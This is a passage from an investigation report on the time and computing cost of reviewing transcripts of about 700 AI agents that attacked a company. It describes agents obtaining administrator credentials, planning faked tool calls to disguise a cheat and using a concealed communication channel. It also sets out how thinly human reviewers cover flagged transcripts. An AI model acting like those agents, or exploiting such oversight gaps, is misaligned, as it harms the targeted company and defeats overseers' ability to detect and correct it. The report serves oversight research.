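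## Human reading time, computing cost and how to divide the work

Every safeguard against a careless or gullible analysis agent takes human time. The three August investigators had little to spare, and by a rough estimate it runs out quickly.

### How long the records take to read

The following figures are illustrative. Three people working ten hours a day for six days have 180 person-hours. Reading the board's 63,000 messages at 20 seconds each would take 350 hours, so they could read only about half of them even if they did nothing else.

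Twenty seconds is also optimistic. It might be enough for someone who already knows the agents' abbreviations and what the sender was working on. A newcomer has to find the passage where the agent wrote the message, and often the one where another agent answered it. If that takes five minutes per message, 180 hours would cover 2,160 messages, or 3.4 per cent of the total.

Transcripts take far longer to read because many are millions of tokens long. A transcript of 3 million tokens contains about 2.25 million words, which would take one person 150 hours at 250 words a minute. The whole team's 180 hours would cover one transcript and a fifth of another. At that length, all 1,300 would take 195,000 hours, or almost a century for one person working 2,000 hours a year.

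Future collections could be much larger. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, an Apollo Research paper (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), makes a similar calculation for the work behind OpenAI's machine-verified solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. About 10,000 agents worked together for 88 hours and generated 130 billion tokens, 33 times the assumed size of the July transcripts. Reading all 130 billion would take one person roughly 3,500 to 4,500 years, full-time.

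Mathematicians do not have to read all of that, because a computer can check the finished proof. No program can check an explanation of why 700 agents attacked a company, so investigators have to go back to the records to check it.

### What a sweep costs in time and money

Three people each reading 250 words a minute read about 1,000 tokens a minute in total. On the first visit, OpenAI let the investigators process up to 40 million tokens a minute with its models. At their request, it raised the limit to 180 million on the second visit and 400 million on the third. If the 1,300 transcripts average 3 million tokens, one sweep of them all processes 3.9 billion tokens.

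| Rate limit (tokens a minute) | One sweep | Twelve sweeps |
|---|---|---|
| 40 million | 98 minutes | 19.5 hours |
| 180 million | 22 minutes | 4.3 hours |
| 400 million | 10 minutes | 2 hours |

These are minimum times, since they leave out the model's answers and all the work that analysis agents do afterwards. The main benefit of a higher limit is that investigators can correct mistakes quickly. With a ten-minute sweep, they can see from the first results that the model is answering the wrong question and run a better version almost at once. If each attempt takes more than an hour and a half, they are more likely to accept a flawed one or to scan a small sample instead. Wijk and colleagues say speed was the reason they often scanned only 10 to 30 transcripts in the early work.

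The investigators estimate that they used about $400,000 in API credits, which pay for sending text to a model from a program. That is roughly $2,200 for each of the 180 hours in the illustration, so the computing almost certainly cost more than the investigators' time. They don't break down the bill. Each dollar charged per million tokens adds $3,900 to the cost of one sweep of 3.9 billion tokens, or $46,800 to the cost of twelve. The rest of the work, including the message tracing and the large groups of sub-agents, cost extra.

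### Who pays for the computing

OpenAI supplied the credits for free. METR takes no payment for assessments, but its policy allows it to accept free credits. This distinction is reasonable because investigators cannot spend credits on salaries or keep unused credits as income. The credits probably cost OpenAI less than $400,000, since it was providing its own service.

The arrangement still gave OpenAI, the company under investigation, a good deal of control over the work. OpenAI limited how fast the investigators could search and could have refused to raise that limit. Its credits paid only for its own models, which made it harder to avoid using one that had taken part in the attack. Both restrictions seem to threaten the investigators' independence more than the value of the credits does.

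METR would have depended on OpenAI even if it had paid the bill itself. The investigators needed the company to switch off the classifiers that block work on hacking, and for some of the analysis they used what they call a "rail-free" version of GPT-5.6 Sol. The standard product might have refused to read the evidence. It would be better for the two sides to agree on a budget, a rate limit and a choice of models before the work begins, when neither knows what the transcripts will show.

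A smaller group would have to search more selectively. With $40,000 and a model that costs $2 per million tokens, it could afford five full sweeps of the assumed set at $7,800 each. If it first used a text rule to pick out the tenth of the text most likely to matter, it could afford about 50 sweeps of that tenth, but it would miss anything the rule had left out.

Alternatively, the group could ask the model all its questions in a single pass. Asking twelve questions at once would cut the text to be processed to a twelfth. But the model might handle each question less thoroughly, and the group would lose the overlap between separate sweeps. In August, because the sweeps overlapped, one of them found a communication channel that the sweep designed to find such channels had missed.

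Even large companies find these searches expensive. The Next Web says almost no other developer could carry out Anthropic's scan of 481 million transcripts. If the 9.2 million transcripts in the scan's second stage averaged only 20,000 tokens, Claude read 184 billion tokens, about 47 times as many as in a full sweep of the July set.

The Next Web also points out that legal duties to report incidents, such as those in the European Union's AI Act, begin when a company knows about one. A company that cannot afford to search its records, or prefers not to, may therefore have nothing to report. This is a good reason to require a minimum search as well as prompt disclosure.

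### Too few people who can do the work

Pilditch and colleagues describe a "human attention bottleneck". Reviewers of long runs need scarce expertise in the run's subject and an ability to connect events that are far apart in the transcript, so more money would not quickly produce more investigators. Reviewers' time also cannot grow as fast as the volume of transcripts or the number of new models.

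Readers of the July records needed an unusual mix of knowledge about software attacks, how the test and its sandboxes worked, and the agents' private vocabulary. METR hired Greenblatt from Redwood Research on contract, and he did most of the transcript analysis. Wijk was later one of four contributors to METR's November assessment of research speed at Anthropic, according to the references in Pistillo and colleagues.

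The overlap is only indirect evidence of a shortage. A small organisation may send the same people to several companies because it trusts them, even if others could do the work. But the overlap suggests that METR would struggle to investigate several large incidents at once.

Adding people partway through an investigation helps less than adding them at the start. A fourth investigator joining for the last two days would have had to learn in hours what the others had learned over two visits, and until then would have relied on the analysis agents even more than the other investigators did. Organisations that expect to investigate such incidents could train people in advance on published records, such as the logs from the German-language wiki.

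### Reading that nobody had time to do

Automated analysis creates text for people to read much faster than it removes it. The analysis agents wrote well over a thousand pages in six days. At 500 words a page, reading a thousand pages once would take 33 hours, or 18 per cent of the team's time, without checking any claims. Pilditch and colleagues warn of the same problem with any model that judges transcripts, because someone has to interpret its explanations too.

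The investigators had little or no time to read the results of three of the twelve final sweeps, and they read those of a fourth only quickly. More computing would not have helped with any of these four. When a team has a high rate limit, the scarce resource is people's time to read results, so before running a sweep the team should decide who will read its results.

A limit on length also helps. If each sweep came with a five-page summary, all twelve summaries would take about two hours to read. But a model may cut the wrong material, as GPT-6 Astra did when it left findings out of its short benchmark reports. Investigators can reduce this risk by asking for a separate file that lists every finding, with one line for each.

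Other leads also went unfollowed. On the evening of July 9, one agent warned the rest to stop an experiment in which they fed far too much text into the record of a tool call, after the volunteers running it had suddenly gone silent. The investigators found that seven agents had stopped running in the five minutes before the warning, while no other five-minute period in the surrounding 16 hours had more than four. This suggests the agents had crashed their own runs, but the investigators had no chance to confirm it.

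Reading the end of each of the seven transcripts would probably have settled the question. At 15 minutes each, that would have taken just under two hours, or about 1 per cent of the team's time. Dropping the lead was reasonable, since the answer would hardly have changed the main conclusions. The team also couldn't have followed every lead like this one, because about a hundred would have used all its time and a thousand transcripts contain far more.

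Some gaps matter more than others. Agents obtained administrator credentials for the package store by July 13, and the investigators do not know whether or how the agents used them. The investigators also did not have time to look for a clear statement of how the agents planned to use faked tool calls to make a cheat look legitimate. That plan bears directly on the agreed question about concealment.

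### The limits of human attention

Even people with enough time to read a whole record make mistakes when they are looking for something rare. Psychologists who study visual search have found that people miss a larger share of targets when targets seldom appear. Most of that work uses images, so it doesn't show how large the effect would be for someone reading transcripts, but it is a reason to expect that a tired reader will overlook something after many harmless passages.

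A scanner saves time and also helps readers stay alert, because they find real cases more often. In the example of a board where 1 per cent of the messages matter, 31 per cent of the flagged ones do. Samples of unflagged items make readers less alert, because almost none of the items matter. Investigators should read these samples in short sessions and not leave them all for the last evening.

Airport security has a direct way to measure lapses of attention. Pistillo and colleagues explain that the US Transportation Security Administration projects images of fictitious weapons onto screeners' live X-ray displays and records how many they spot. US clinical laboratories must similarly process samples for which only the regulator knows the results.

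Investigators could do the same by having an analysis agent insert known cases into the passages that people read. As with planted cases for models, the results would probably overstate performance, because readers are more careful when they suspect a test.

Investigators can also rely too heavily on a machine's advice. Pistillo and colleagues cite an Anthropic trial in which each participant worked with an AI agent that had covert instructions to favour one option. Participants chose that option 86 per cent of the time, but Pistillo and colleagues do not say how often they would have chosen it unaided, so the size of the effect is unclear. The participants were making research decisions, not checking transcripts, but investigators who read an analysis agent's summary before the passage it describes could be swayed in a similar way.

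The simplest protection is to read the passage and write down a judgement before opening the summary. Reading is slower without the context the summary provides, and some July passages would have been impossible to understand without at least a glossary. Investigators could reserve this method for the passages behind their main conclusions, where adopting the summary's opinion would do the most damage.

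### How much developers' own staff read

Company staff also have more transcripts than they can read each week. Pistillo and colleagues calculate from Anthropic's published figures that the company's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week on its most-used internal platform. After automated filtering and AI summaries narrow the choice, people read about 50 of these, or about one in 2,000.

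The monitors flag only one or two transcripts in every thousand, so the platform must produce some 50 to 100 million a week. People read 50 of these, or about one in every one to two million. If each took an hour, this would occupy little more than one full-time reviewer. OpenAI's monitors escalated between 0.001 and 0.01 per cent of its internal coding runs for human review, but the two figures are not directly comparable because the companies count different things.

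A low share is not necessarily a failure. If the filters reliably moved the worst cases to the top, reading 50 might be enough, and reading 500 would add little. But the companies have published little evidence on how well the last steps work. Anthropic acknowledges that it did not extensively evaluate its summaries or human review, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for reviewers as future work. Apollo has tested both companies' automatic monitors by inserting failures into real transcripts, but Pistillo and colleagues know of no published test of the people who read what the monitors flag.

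Pistillo and colleagues also worry about a sudden surge in flags. If an incident produced 5,000 flags and staff kept reading 50 transcripts a week, clearing the backlog would take 100 weeks. The example is less alarming than it sounds, because Anthropic's monitors flag 20 times as many in a normal week, and the filters would discard most of the 5,000 unless nearly all were serious. They also accept that a company could speed up its reviews in an emergency. But an incident might well produce thousands of serious flags, as 700 agents attacking one company could have done.

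Deciding what to do also takes time. In one incident OpenAI disclosed in September, its monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes. A person began to review it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours.

These figures mean that company staff may have read very little of the evidence before an outside investigation begins. When employees describe what the agents did, they may be repeating a model's summary, so an investigator should ask them which transcripts they have read themselves.

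### A plan for 180 hours

The plan below is for three people with six ten-hour days, about 1,300 long transcripts and a high rate limit. It assumes that reading a passage of 5,000 tokens takes 15 minutes. The division of work is a judgement, and the numbers are there mainly to show how much time and computing each choice takes.

| Work | Hours | Share | What the hours allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking the data and directing scans | 30 | 17% | Completeness tests, twelve questions, trial runs |
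| Random reading | 30 | 17% | 80 passages and 300 messages |
| Top-rated hits | 45 | 25% | 180 passages, or 15 per sweep |
| Unflagged samples | 20 | 11% | 80 passages |
| Interviews | 15 | 8% | Nine interviews of 50 minutes, with two investigators at each |
| Writing | 40 | 22% | One full draft, checked against the records |

People would read 340 transcript passages containing 1.7 million tokens in total. That is about 0.04 per cent of the assumed total, so the choice of passages matters much more than reading speed.

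**Checking the data and directing scans** comes first because missing transcripts can make all the later reading misleading. Analysis agents can do most of the searching in a completeness test, but people have to decide what to test, read the failures and ask the company for whatever is missing. The rest of this time goes on writing questions for the scanner and correcting them after a trial on a few transcripts. If the rate limit is low, the team should run the full sweeps overnight.

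**Random reading** should start on the first day, before anyone has seen a model's account of events. It is meant to suggest questions that nobody has yet thought to ask a model. Wijk and colleagues read some passages selected at random, but analysis agents chose most of the passages they read. This plan sets aside 20 hours for reading one passage from each of 80 random transcripts, and ten hours for reading random messages at two minutes each.

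Reading 80 random passages is enough to reveal common behaviour. Behaviour that appears in 5 per cent of passages has a 98 per cent chance of turning up at least once, but behaviour that appears in 1 per cent has only a 55 per cent chance, so random reading cannot replace the sweeps.

**Top-rated hits** get the largest share of reading time because they will supply most of the published examples, and because a person who reads them can catch a summary that makes a malicious act sound harmless. Fifteen passages per sweep is an average. Investigators should read 30 or more when a sweep supports a disputed conclusion, such as one about the agents' motive for the attack, but five can be enough when it only confirms a company's own account. They should also read some lower-rated hits to check whether the model's ratings make sense.

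Without unflagged samples, a finding that something never happened depends entirely on the scanner, but these samples are the easiest part to cut when time runs short. Spreading 80 passages over twelve sweeps would leave fewer than seven for each, too few to be useful. The team should use them all to check one or two important negative findings, such as the claim that no agent alerted a human.

Half of the 80 unflagged passages could be chosen at random. If none of those 40 showed the behaviour, it could still be present in up to 7 per cent of all unflagged passages, so the other half should come from a search for likely words, such as "notify" or "report this". A few planted cases among them would show whether the reader was still paying attention.

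**Interviews** are useful for the few hours they take, since an employee can explain in minutes how colleagues selected a dataset. Some should take place later in the review. The August investigators interviewed roughly eight researchers on their first visit, before discovering the faked tool calls or understanding who PHASEONE was. A team could hold five interviews in the first two days and four in the last two, when it has specific explanations to test.

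Writing may seem to take too much of the time on site. The August investigators wrote part of a draft during their first visit to OpenAI, then did much of the editing elsewhere over the next three weeks. If investigators can count on that extra time, they could move perhaps 20 of the 40 hours from writing to reading.

Investigators discover which claims they cannot yet support when they start writing, and they can fill those gaps only while they still have the transcripts. In a six-day review, they should therefore draft the main conclusions by the end of the fourth day and use the last two days to look for evidence against those conclusions.
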